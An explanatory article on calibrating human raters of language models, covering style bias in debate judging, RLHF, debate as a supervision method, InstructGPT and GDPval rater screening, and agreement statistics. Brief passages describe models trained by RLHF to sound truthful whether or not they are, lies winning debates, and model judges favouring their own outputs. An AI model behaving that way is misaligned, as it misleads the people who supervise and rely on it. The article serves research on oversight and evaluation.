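# Calibrating human judges of language models, and style bias in pairwise debate grading

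## What human judges are asked to decide

In human evaluation, people grade the text that language models write. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A computer can grade some of what these models write, such as answers to sums and code that comes with tests. Summaries, cover letters and replies to people in distress have no answer key, so developers ask people to grade them.

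Open-ended requests are common. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted the requests that users sent to OpenAI's models. About 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification and question answering, which automatic metrics handle well.

A rater is a person who scores or compares such outputs. Language models now do much of this grading, as model judges. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes this to human annotation being slow and costly, and to disagreement between annotators, which makes results hard to reproduce when testing has to run continuously. But models are still trained on human verdicts, and model judges are still measured against them. For *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of AI personal assistants, two of the authors scored 48 samples without seeing the model judge's scores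 or each other's. Their scores were within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of the samples, while the model judge was within 0.25 of their average on 68.8%. Outside raters might well agree less, because people who build a test together probably share a view of what it rewards. *QQJ* (2026) points out that human verdicts also shift with the rater's expertise, the framing of the task and the design of the scoring guide.

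### Three grading tasks

The simplest task is to score one output. Ouyang and colleagues had raters score the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response made up facts. Suppose the request is for a short story in which a bear visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. If the bear never goes home, the rater records that the story broke an instruction, then has to decide whether it still deserves a 5 based on their own idea of what a 5 is.

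In pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two outputs instead of scoring them on a scale. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare models with professionals on real office work. An expert might read a client's request and the attached files, then choose between two unlabelled slide decks, one by a person and one by a model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. A choice between two outputs doesn't show whether both are good or both are poor, but it is easy to combine with other choices. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise verdicts.

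In a debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a rater, here called the judge, picks one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), the debaters were language models arguing over a detective story. They accused different suspects, only one of whom was guilty. The judge had not read the story and had to name the culprit from six speeches, so all of the judge's evidence came from debaters arguing to win.

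### Which side is right, and who argued better

A debate judge can be asked which side is right or which side argued better, and the answers may differ. Liu and colleagues asked judges to identify the guilty suspect and paid a $0.50 bonus for a correct answer. A judge at a school debating tournament is supposed to reward the side that performed better, even if the judge believes that side is wrong.

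*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems, suggests telling judges that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". It notes that habits from competitive debate could interfere. Competitive debaters lose credit for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered, whereas in the proposed game a debater need only expose a flaw in one argument. In the paper's example, one debater makes an emotionally convincing point and a weaker one. The opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, which should decide the debate, but the judge may still believe the convincing one.

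Whether style should affect the verdict depends on the question the judge is asked. Fluent delivery is not evidence of who committed a crime, so a judge who is asked that question and decides based on fluency is making an error. This error is called style bias, a shift in verdicts caused by style when the grading question is about substance. When the question is who argued better, clarity and tone are part of the performance, so the verdict should reflect them.

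Office work falls in between. The experts in the study by Patwardhan and colleagues often weighed structure, format and aesthetics along with correctness, as a client would. Among the models they tested in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on aesthetics and GPT-5 on accuracy. A single win rate combines these strengths, so a reader who cares only about accuracy cannot recover it from the total. Even under the instruction by Irving and colleagues, good expression earns some credit, because a true statement is not very "useful" if the judge cannot follow it.

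### Why style is hard to separate from substance

Style means the features of expression, such as length, formatting, tone and jargon, that can change while the claims and evidence stay the same. This definition can be hard to apply because a longer answer may be padded or may contain more claims or evidence.

When Liu and colleagues built their debates, they wrote a content plan that fixed each speech's arguments and evidence, and a separate style plan for the wording. They could add jargon by changing only the style plan, but they had to give one side an additional supporting reason to make it wordier. A judge who preferred the wordier side may therefore have been responding to the extra reason.

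*GDPval* also makes it hard to separate the effects of content and presentation. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it to check its work for correctness, inspect its page layouts and avoid wordiness. Its win rate among human expert graders rose by 5 percentage points, but the prompt asked for better content and better presentation at once, so the gain cannot be attributed to either one alone. The experts may also have guessed the source of an unlabelled document from its style, since some models often used em dashes or the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

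A change in tone can also change the claim. "The drug works" expresses more confidence than "the drug probably works," and the evidence may justify only one of them. A fair test of style bias therefore has to hold the stated degree of certainty fixed or treat it as part of the content.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and validity is whether it measures the quality it is supposed to. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), random error, which varies from one repetition to the next, reduces reliability, while systematic error, which pushes results in one direction, reduces validity.

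Human graders can be checked for two kinds of consistency. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters judge the same items, and it is measured with agreement coefficients. Intra-rater reliability is how consistently one rater judges the same item on separate occasions. Neither shows that a verdict is correct. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of model judges that score essays, likewise defines a reproducible score in terms of "consistency, not correctness".

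Poor reliability nevertheless limits how much validity anyone can demonstrate. In classical test theory, noise in two measures shrinks the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality test with a reliability of 0.40. Even if the test and a perfectly reliable criterion measured exactly the same trait, the highest correlation between them would be √0.40, or about 0.63. The same arithmetic applies to a rater's scores.

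High reliability does not guarantee that judgments are valid. Raters who all prefer longer answers will agree with one another, and their agreement will look like evidence of good judging. A bias that all raters share does not show up in an agreement figure, so style bias has to be tested in separate experiments.

Disagreement can be just as hard to interpret. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three expert raters scored chatbot answers about mental health. Rater A gave 170 answers a 4 for how well they kept appropriate boundaries, and rater C gave 163 of those answers a 2. C also saw more potential harm in the answers than the other raters did, which fits a coherent, stricter view of what such a chatbot should do rather than carelessness. The difference is systematic but still appears in the data as low agreement, and the scores alone do not show whose standard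 is right.

### Two meanings of calibration

Raters A and C applied different standards. Rater calibration means training, testing and correcting raters so that they apply the same standard.

Confidence calibration is how closely a judge's stated probabilities match how often the judge is right. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked debate judges for probabilities as well as a verdict, for example 70% for one answer and 30% for the other. A judge is well calibrated in this sense if the answers they rate at 70% are correct about 70% of the time.

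Judges' stated probabilities are often summarized with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who gives 70% to an answer scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it is correct and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it is wrong. If such answers are correct 70% of the time, the average is 0.21. A judge who says 50% every time scores 0.25. That judge is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are correct, but doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so calibration has to be read together with accuracy.

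A panel can be well calibrated in one sense and badly in the other, since its members may share the same standard and all be overconfident. Confidence calibration also requires known outcomes, which many of the questions people grade do not have.

### From verdicts to training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments to train language models. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on example answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly.

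The reward model assigns every output a number, r. Training fits these numbers so that

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The formula does not account for why raters prefer an answer. If they choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time, length alone is worth a point of reward, and the language model will learn to write longer answers. Michael and colleagues similarly warn that where raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

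Debate was meant to help such raters. In the proposal by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. One system gains exactly what the other loses. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge does not need to know any of this beforehand or hear every argument about both places. If both debaters are strong, the one line of argument they choose to pursue is evidence about all the lines they did not.

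An argument from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, supports the proposal. A judge who can only make quick checks and sees a single proposed solution can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and human judges are not algorithms.

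"AI safety via debate" relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and training systems to win debates produces honest systems. The paper calls this an empirical question for any particular setting. Its early test used images of handwritten digits, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. That is encouraging, but the players could not lie about a pixel or use words to argue about it, so the experiment could not test how rhetoric affects a human judge.

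Two early papers raised doubts about the premise. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) observed that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer in some debates. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggested that debate would amplify a strong judge's abilities and a weak judge's biases. They offered this as an intuition, and did not know whether most people would be strong or weak judges.

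To test the premise on people, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline to compare with debate. In consultancy, the judge talks to a single consultant, who argues for one answer and has a 50% chance of having been assigned the wrong one. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so that judges in both conditions had the same amount to read in each round. Consultancy is a deliberate worst case of RLHF, with a single expert whom the judge cannot trust and no opponent to point out the flaws. The study's debates also departed from the original proposal, which lets both debaters choose the same answer so that nobody has to lie. One debater always had to defend the wrong answer, so that the experimenters could count how often a lie wins.

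## Selecting and training raters: InstructGPT and GDPval

All of these methods depend on the raters. To calibrate them, a project can write guidelines, test applicants, give raters practice with feedback and have them discuss their disagreements. During grading, it can mix in check items and repeated items and ask an adjudicator to settle disputes. Each step takes time and money, so many projects use only some of them.

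OpenAI has described the raters it used for two projects. For InstructGPT, the models that Ouyang and colleagues trained in 2022, contractors ranked outputs on almost any subject. For GDPval, professionals compared documents from their own line of work.

### The steps of rater calibration

Calibration starts with written guidelines because raters need them to share a standard. Ouyang and colleagues asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the premise rather than say the reason is unclear. Under the guidelines for the final evaluations, labelers should normally prefer the more truthful and harmless output when these criteria conflict. They should choose the more helpful one only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task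 is not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law.

An anchored example also includes a score. For the story in which the bear never goes home, an anchor would pair a story that has the same fault with a score of 4 out of 7 and explain why the missing ending lowered the score.

While drafting guidelines, researchers may find that raters have no good way to answer a question. OpenAI at first asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. Labelers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class. Even when guidelines are good, researchers can't tell from the guidelines alone whether raters have understood them.

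A screening test compares an applicant's ratings with a key, usually the researchers' own ratings. It catches people who misunderstand the task or can't do it. Researchers can also use agreement with the key to select an elite group, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes projects that relied on such "super raters". But a careless applicant and a careful one who disagrees with the researchers can get the same low score. Short tests are also noisy. On a test with 20 comparisons and a 75% cutoff, an applicant who would match the key 75% of the time in the long run fails about 38% of the time, and one whose long-run rate is 65% passes about 25% of the time.

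Practice items with feedback teach raters the scoring standard as well as test them on it. For *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organization RAND had three administrative assistants score student essays from 1 to 6. The assistants first scored eight practice items and saw the gold-standard scores for them.

Personnel psychologists have a fuller version of this, called frame-of-reference training, for people who rate employees. The trainer explains what each dimension of performance means and shows examples at several levels. Trainees then rate more examples, and the trainer gives them the target scores and the reasons for them. The training aims to replace each rater's own idea of a 4 with a shared one, which a general warning against leniency does not do.

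Through practice, raters can find and correct their disagreements with the key while there is still time, but practice doesn't show whether they will apply what they learned to unfamiliar material. The RAND study can't show how much practice helped, either. Three research assistants who marked biology answers without training had a larger average error than the essay scorers (0.187 against 0.159, adjusted for the different scoring scales), but they were ticking off items on a checklist rather than giving an essay one overall score.

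Raters learn the right score from feedback, and by discussing their scores they can also learn why they disagreed. The experts who gave the same mental health answers 4s and 2s might have found that they disagreed about what a chatbot should do for someone in distress, which is a question for the guideline writers. Discussion won't reveal a mistake that all the raters make, and some may change their scores only to defer to the most senior or most confident colleague. Raters should therefore record their scores before they talk and then score new items separately. They may agree on the old items only out of politeness, but if they agree on the new ones, they have probably learned a common standard.

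Hidden check items, or honeypots, are items with known answers that project staff mix into the ordinary work to catch raters who guess, rush or misread the question. Dev and colleagues used none and filtered out only scores outside the permitted range, so a grader who gave every essay a 4 would have passed. Very easy check items catch only people who aren't reading. To catch style bias, a check item has to set style against substance, for example by pairing a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one, and its answer key has to come from someone who wasn't misled by the polish.

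Raters may also become stricter as they see more good answers, or more careless as they tire. A project can detect this drift by showing a rater the same item early and late without telling them. If the scores change in both directions, the rater is inconsistent, but if most change in the same direction, the rater's standard has changed. Repeated items don't reveal a constant bias, and a rater who recognises an item may just remember the earlier score.

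The RAND essay task shows why a project has to plan for drift. Each grader scored 47 essays once each, in a fixed order, in a single session of about five hours. If a grader's errors grew towards the end, the cause could be fatigue or harder essays late in the list. A change in the guidelines can also look like drift. OpenAI amended its instructions during the InstructGPT project, so a labeler who changed a verdict might have been following the new version correctly.

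Adjudication comes last, when a third person, often a more experienced one, decides the cases on which two raters disagree. This settles individual cases and shows which parts of the guidelines cause the most disputes. It doesn't catch mistakes that both raters made, because only disagreements go to the adjudicator. It also requires at least two verdicts per case, and OpenAI collected only one for most InstructGPT comparisons because of cost. Adjudicating single cases doesn't change a rater's general severity either, but a project can correct for that statistically.

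### How OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labelers

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Earlier projects of this kind had mostly dealt with summaries, but InstructGPT's users could ask about nearly anything, so Ouyang and colleagues looked for people who would notice sensitive or harmful content.

Applicants flagged sensitive material in a set of prompts and outputs that the researchers had already labelled. They ranked several outputs by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Applicants also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, applicants said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could identify sensitive speech for many groups but could not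 legally hire on demographic criteria, so it relied on these self-assessments.

The cutoffs were about 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. OpenAI treated them as soft and made the final choice subjectively. The ranking cutoff was fairly demanding. In an earlier study of summaries that Ouyang and colleagues cite, researchers agreed with one another only 73 ± 4% of the time. If ranking was about as hard as comparing those summaries, applicants needed roughly the level of agreement found among researchers.

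After onboarding, the contractors worked from detailed instructions and asked questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could communicate closely with people who did the task full-time.

The labelers OpenAI screened to produce InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second, held-out group from the same vendors. These labelers took no screening test and produced no training data, yet they agreed with one another more often, 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

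This surprising result doesn't show that screening reduced agreement. The screening test measured agreement with the researchers, which doesn't guarantee agreement between labelers. If two labelers each match the researchers on 75% of pairs, and their misses are unrelated, they will match each other on only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. OpenAI also screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, which may give labelers more reasons to disagree. Or the held-out labelers may have had easier pairs, in which one output was plainly better. Distinguishing these explanations would require both sets of labelers to judge the same outputs.

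### How professionals graded GDPval

GDPval relied much more on the standards people bring from their jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals from 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. Applicants needed at least four years of experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Those selected had an average of 14 years of experience. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks to the full set.

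The GDPval researchers read every early task, identified the professionals whose tasks were consistently good, and trained them to review other people's. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who mentored others. At least three people reviewed each task, and the researchers kept checking tasks that reviewers had approved. This process resembles calibration, but its purpose was to produce good tasks. OpenAI brought in additional professionals to grade the results, and the paper gives much less detail about how OpenAI prepared them.

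The graders compared outputs blind on 220 tasks and wrote a detailed justification for each ranking. OpenAI collected three outputs from each model for each task and had three people grade each output against the professional's version, which gives nine comparisons for each model on each task.

To measure agreement, OpenAI gave a verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂,

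agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders who pick opposite sides score 0, and a grader who declares a tie scores 0.5 with anyone who picks a side. Average agreement across pairs of graders was 70.8%. This figure is not corrected for chance, as an agreement coefficient would be, and graders who flipped coins between win and loss would reach 50%.

If there were no ties and every output had exactly three graders, a unanimous verdict would count as 100% agreement and a two-to-one split as 33%, because only one of its three pairs agrees. An average of 70.8% would then mean that the graders were unanimous on about 56% of outputs and split on the other 44%. A single grader's verdict on a single document is therefore weak evidence, although many such verdicts can give a steady win rate over hundreds of comparisons.

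Some of this disagreement probably arose because the documents were close in quality. Agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement can therefore fall as models improve, even if the graders are no worse.

OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5. It agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. It did worse on the output of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access, so OpenAI left those tasks out of the calculation. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading.

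In an exercise close to adjudication, OpenAI took tasks that GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and asked other experts how serious the failure was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In about 23% of ratings, the experts said the model's version was better, and in about 29% they called it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. These ratings are useful for judging how bad a loss is, but they would be a poor way to correct the win rate, because the second group reviewed only losses and its corrections could only help the model. A fair adjudication would also include a sample of the model's wins.

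### Formatting and accuracy in the graders' reasons

Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the experts' written justifications by the main reason for each preference. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 most often lost because they failed to follow instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised files they did not deliver, ignored reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. GPT-5 and Grok made the fewest accuracy errors.

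At least some of GPT-5's losses reflect real defects in its files rather than style bias. Before OpenAI improved its prompt, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. The new prompt removed the squares and reduced the PowerPoint figure to 64%. A grader is right to mark down a slide that a client can't fully read, because some of its content is lost. Choosing between two readable slides because one has a more attractive font would be closer to style bias, at least if the question were about accuracy.

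The categories can't separate these cases. OpenAI gave each justification at most one label and left it blank when the reason was unclear, so a document with a wrong total and an ugly layout would count under only one label. The justifications are also the graders' own accounts of their decisions. A grader who trusts a document more because of its clean layout may sincerely write that its analysis was more accurate.

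Asking separate questions about rigour and presentation would help. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does this in AA-Briefcase, a newer test of office work. It reports separate results for pass-or-fail items covering instructions, evidence and conclusions, for a pairwise comparison of which submission is more rigorous and better supported, and for another of which is more professionally presented. Readers can then see when a model wins on presentation alone, though good presentation can still influence the verdict on rigour.

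### How people use GDPval in 2026

Patwardhan and colleagues published GDPval at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) write in *GDPx* that GDPval and its derivatives are the most popular general-purpose benchmark in the material that accompanies major model releases. They also call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for current models, because OpenAI designed it before AI agents, which use tools to work through long tasks, were common. They were introducing a competing benchmark, so they had a reason to stress GDPval's weaknesses.

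Two of their complaints appear in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The first is that GDPval's prompts supply all the context, whereas gathering context is a large part of most jobs. OpenAI's results support this. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, partly because the model struggled to work out what was missing. But fuller prompts give graders a clearer basis for comparison, and graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. Vaguer, more realistic tasks might well lower the graders' agreement.

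The other complaint is that experts agreed only 71% of the time. That is a good reason not to trust small differences between models. But the disagreement doesn't show that the professionals graded badly, since two competent managers can reasonably prefer different versions of the same report.

Many people now encounter GDPval through a version that doesn't use its original graders. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lets models use a command line and browse the web while they work on OpenAI's tasks. It turns blind pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models predicts how often one will beat the other. A judge panel makes the comparisons, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an earlier version that used a single model judge,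 Gemini 3 Pro. A high rating from a model judge shows how professionals would grade the work only to the extent that the judge agrees with them, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them less on some models than on others.

### Do raters just learn the author's taste?

The main objection to calibration is that it may make raters agree by teaching them one person's preferences. Higher agreement would then look like better measurement even though the raters were only following those preferences. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) makes a related point about InstructGPT, describing the onboarding, detailed instructions and chat room answers as a way of "reinforcing" the human workers, much as their feedback reinforced the model.

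Ouyang and colleagues largely accept this. They write that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, since they wrote the instructions and decided the edge cases. The screening had a similar effect before training began, because it favoured applicants who already agreed with them.

InstructGPT's hedging shows how instructions to raters can shape a model's behavior. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed several factors, although the pumpkin would almost certainly burst. OpenAI suspected that this hedging came partly from its instruction to reward "epistemic humility", or honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Labelers may have followed the instruction faithfully and rewarded hedging where a plain answer would have been better. Practice items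 and hidden checks would not have caught this if their answer keys had also favored hedging.

OpenAI replies that the results held for people outside the original group. The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had produced the training data. In another test, OpenAI divided its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and used the models to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for the labelers whose choices had been used in training.

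These results are good evidence against the worry that the models had learned the quirks of a few individuals, but weaker evidence against the broader objection. All five groups had passed the same screening and worked for the same researchers. The held-out labelers had not passed the screening, but they came from the same vendors, and any instructions they shared with the first group could have pushed both groups towards the same answers. A stronger test would give different guidelines to comparable groups, have them rate the same outputs, and measure how much their verdicts differ. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect the data.

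Leaving raters untrained doesn't solve the problem, because they would still have tastes that nobody had written down. Written guidelines at least let an outsider find the rule about humility and argue that it goes too far. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeler could therefore be right to choose one answer in training and the other in the evaluation, which would look inconsistent to anyone who hadn't seen the guidelines.

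The objection is most serious when the target scores are opinions. A rater who moves closer to a trainer's scores for tone or elegance has learned the trainer's standard, whether or not it is right. When someone can check the answer, such as whether a summary invents a fact or a total is wrong, training can make raters measurably more accurate, as long as the person who writes the answer key checks the facts rather than scoring by impression.

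## Measuring and reporting agreement between raters

Raters using the same rubric can still disagree about almost everything. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, Mohsin (2025) had five raters grade five language models' answers to questions about 10-K filings, the annual reports that US public companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. For each of 21 filings, from seven large technology companies over three years, each model read part of the filing and answered ten open-ended questions, such as what competitive position the company held. This produced 1,050 answers, which the raters scored from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy.

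Mohsin measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The study's 25 alphas, one for each quality of each model's answers, run from −0.071 to 0.125, and five are negative. Even for factual accuracy, which a rater can check against the filing, the highest value was 0.101. Mohsin calls the raters experts, but they came from engineering and language processing, not finance.

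Because the raters disagreed, Mohsin did not treat any one rater's scores as the truth, and wrote that later analyses would use averages and models that account for differences between raters. However, the reported human scores are plain averages without uncertainty intervals: 4.08 for GPT-4, 4.01 for both Perplexity and Gemini, 3.99 for Claude and 3.92 for DeepSeek. Mohsin describes these gaps as tendencies, and the scores support little more than that. Only three of the five raters gave GPT-4 the highest average, while one rated Claude highest and another Gemini.

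The scores still contain some information, since all five raters gave Gemini the lowest average for conciseness and put DeepSeek first or tied for first. Alpha could still be near zero because Mohsin calculated it within each model. For Gemini, it measures whether the raters agree on which of Gemini's answers are more concise. If the answers are all about equally wordy, there is little to agree on. An agreement coefficient therefore depends on how much the items differ as well as on how well the raters judge.

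### How the coefficients work

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. The 70.8% figure for GDPval's graders is percent agreement with half credit for ties. This measure is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance, which depends on how often raters use each label. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each use the first of two labels 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time. If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

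Most coefficients correct for this with the same general formula, which *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes in terms of observed and expected agreement:

coefficient = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate p_e.

**Cohen's kappa** is for two raters who sort the same items into categories. Its p_e is the product of the two raters' shares for each category, summed over all categories. If one rater picks A 60% of the time and the other picks it 70%, p_e is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

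**Fleiss' kappa** extends the idea to larger groups. Every item needs the same number of ratings, but they can come from different people. If n raters judge an item and n_q of them choose category q, then

agreement on the item = Σ n_q(n_q − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

When three raters split two to one on an item, their agreement on it is 2/6, or one third. The average agreement over all items is p_o, and p_e is the sum of the squares of each category's share of the pooled ratings.

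**Krippendorff's alpha** compares disagreement instead of agreement. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, give it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o measures how much the raters actually disagreed, and D_e how much they would disagree by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits projects in which each person judges only some of the items. The researcher chooses how much each disagreement counts. Disagreements between unordered verdicts all count the same, but with scores, a 4 against a 5 can count for less than a 1 against a 5. This choice can change the coefficient a lot. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters who disagreed about how easy a model was to access were always one level apart. Coefficients weighted by distance gave 0.912, while an unweighted kappa was lower because it counted each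 one-level difference as a full disagreement.

**The intraclass correlation (ICC)** is for numerical scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat each score as the sum of an overall mean, an item effect, a rater effect and an error. If V stands for the variance of each part,

ICC for one rater = V_item / (V_item + V_rater + V_error)

ICC for the average of k raters = V_item / [V_item + (V_rater + V_error) / k]

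In practice, they estimate the value for one rater from an analysis of variance of n items and k raters:

ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / [MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E)]

MS_I, MS_R and MS_E are the mean squares for items, raters and error. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this version of the ICC falls when one rater is harsher than another. If one rater scores three answers 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, their correlation is 1 but the ICC is 0.33. If the data allow it, a severity model could correct for this constant gap.

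Mohsin also calculated single-rater ICCs, and the highest was 0.119. By the formula for averaged ratings, a panel of five such raters would have an ICC of about 0.40. Even in this best case, most of the variance in the panel's scores would be noise.

Li and colleagues also warn that a pooled figure can be high even when agreement on some tasks is low. Their panel of six model judges was highly reliable across items pooled from six benchmarks, but the models agreed much less on open-ended tasks such as rating summaries.

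**Gwet's AC1** uses the general formula with a different estimate of chance:

p_e = Σ π_q(1 − π_q) / (Q − 1)

Q is the number of categories and π_q is the average share of ratings in category q. *LiveMedBench* (2026) used AC1 for physicians' ratings because kappa can be very low when most ratings fall in one category, even if the physicians nearly always agree.

### The prevalence problem

Suppose two raters each compare 100 pairs of answers, labelled A and B, and agree on 90 of them. If each rater picks A 50 times, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so

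κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

If each rater picks A 90 times, chance agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The raters agree just as often in both cases, but kappa nearly halves. Alpha falls in the same way, while AC1 rises.

| Measure | Each rater picks A 50 times | Each rater picks A 90 times |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
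| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The same thing happens in real data. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three people classify texts from 14 political science studies. On texts about commercial issues, they agreed 90.0% of the time and alpha was 0.372. On texts about fiscal policy, they agreed slightly less, 88.0% of the time, but alpha was 0.734. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly zero on some tasks because one rater gave every item the same label. If both raters give every item that same label, observed and expected agreement are both 1, and kappa is 0/0, which is undefined.

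Many researchers respond by reporting AC1. In *DistressBench* (2026), three clinicians rated how language models supported people in crisis. Their kappa for whether a reply moralized was only 0.206, which the paper attributes to the uneven distribution of ratings. For whether a reply calmed the situation down, close to 45% of ratings were positive, and kappa (0.614) and AC1 (0.623) were nearly the same, so the choice of statistic made little difference.

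But a low kappa can also reflect a real problem. In the example with 90 votes for A, both raters pick A on 85 pairs, both pick B on 5, and they disagree on 10. Each rater picks B ten times, and the other agrees on only five of those. If B means "this reply is dangerous", each rater misses half the replies the other flags as dangerous, and an AC1 of 0.88 hides this. The four counts (85, 5, 5 and 5) show it directly, so a study with lopsided verdicts should report them alongside any coefficient.

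### Why placement should be random

In a pairwise study, kappa depends on which answer the researcher calls A. Suppose each of the 100 pairs contains one answer from a new model and one from an old model. If the new model's answer is always A and each rater prefers it 90 times, kappa is 0.44. If a coin toss decides which answer is A, each rater will pick A about 50 times and kappa will be about 0.80, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

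When the labels follow the model, kappa measures how well the raters agree about the few pairs in which the old model did better. When the labels are random, it measures how well they agree about which of two answers is better. Researchers running a pairwise study usually want the second measure, but they should state how they labelled the answers.

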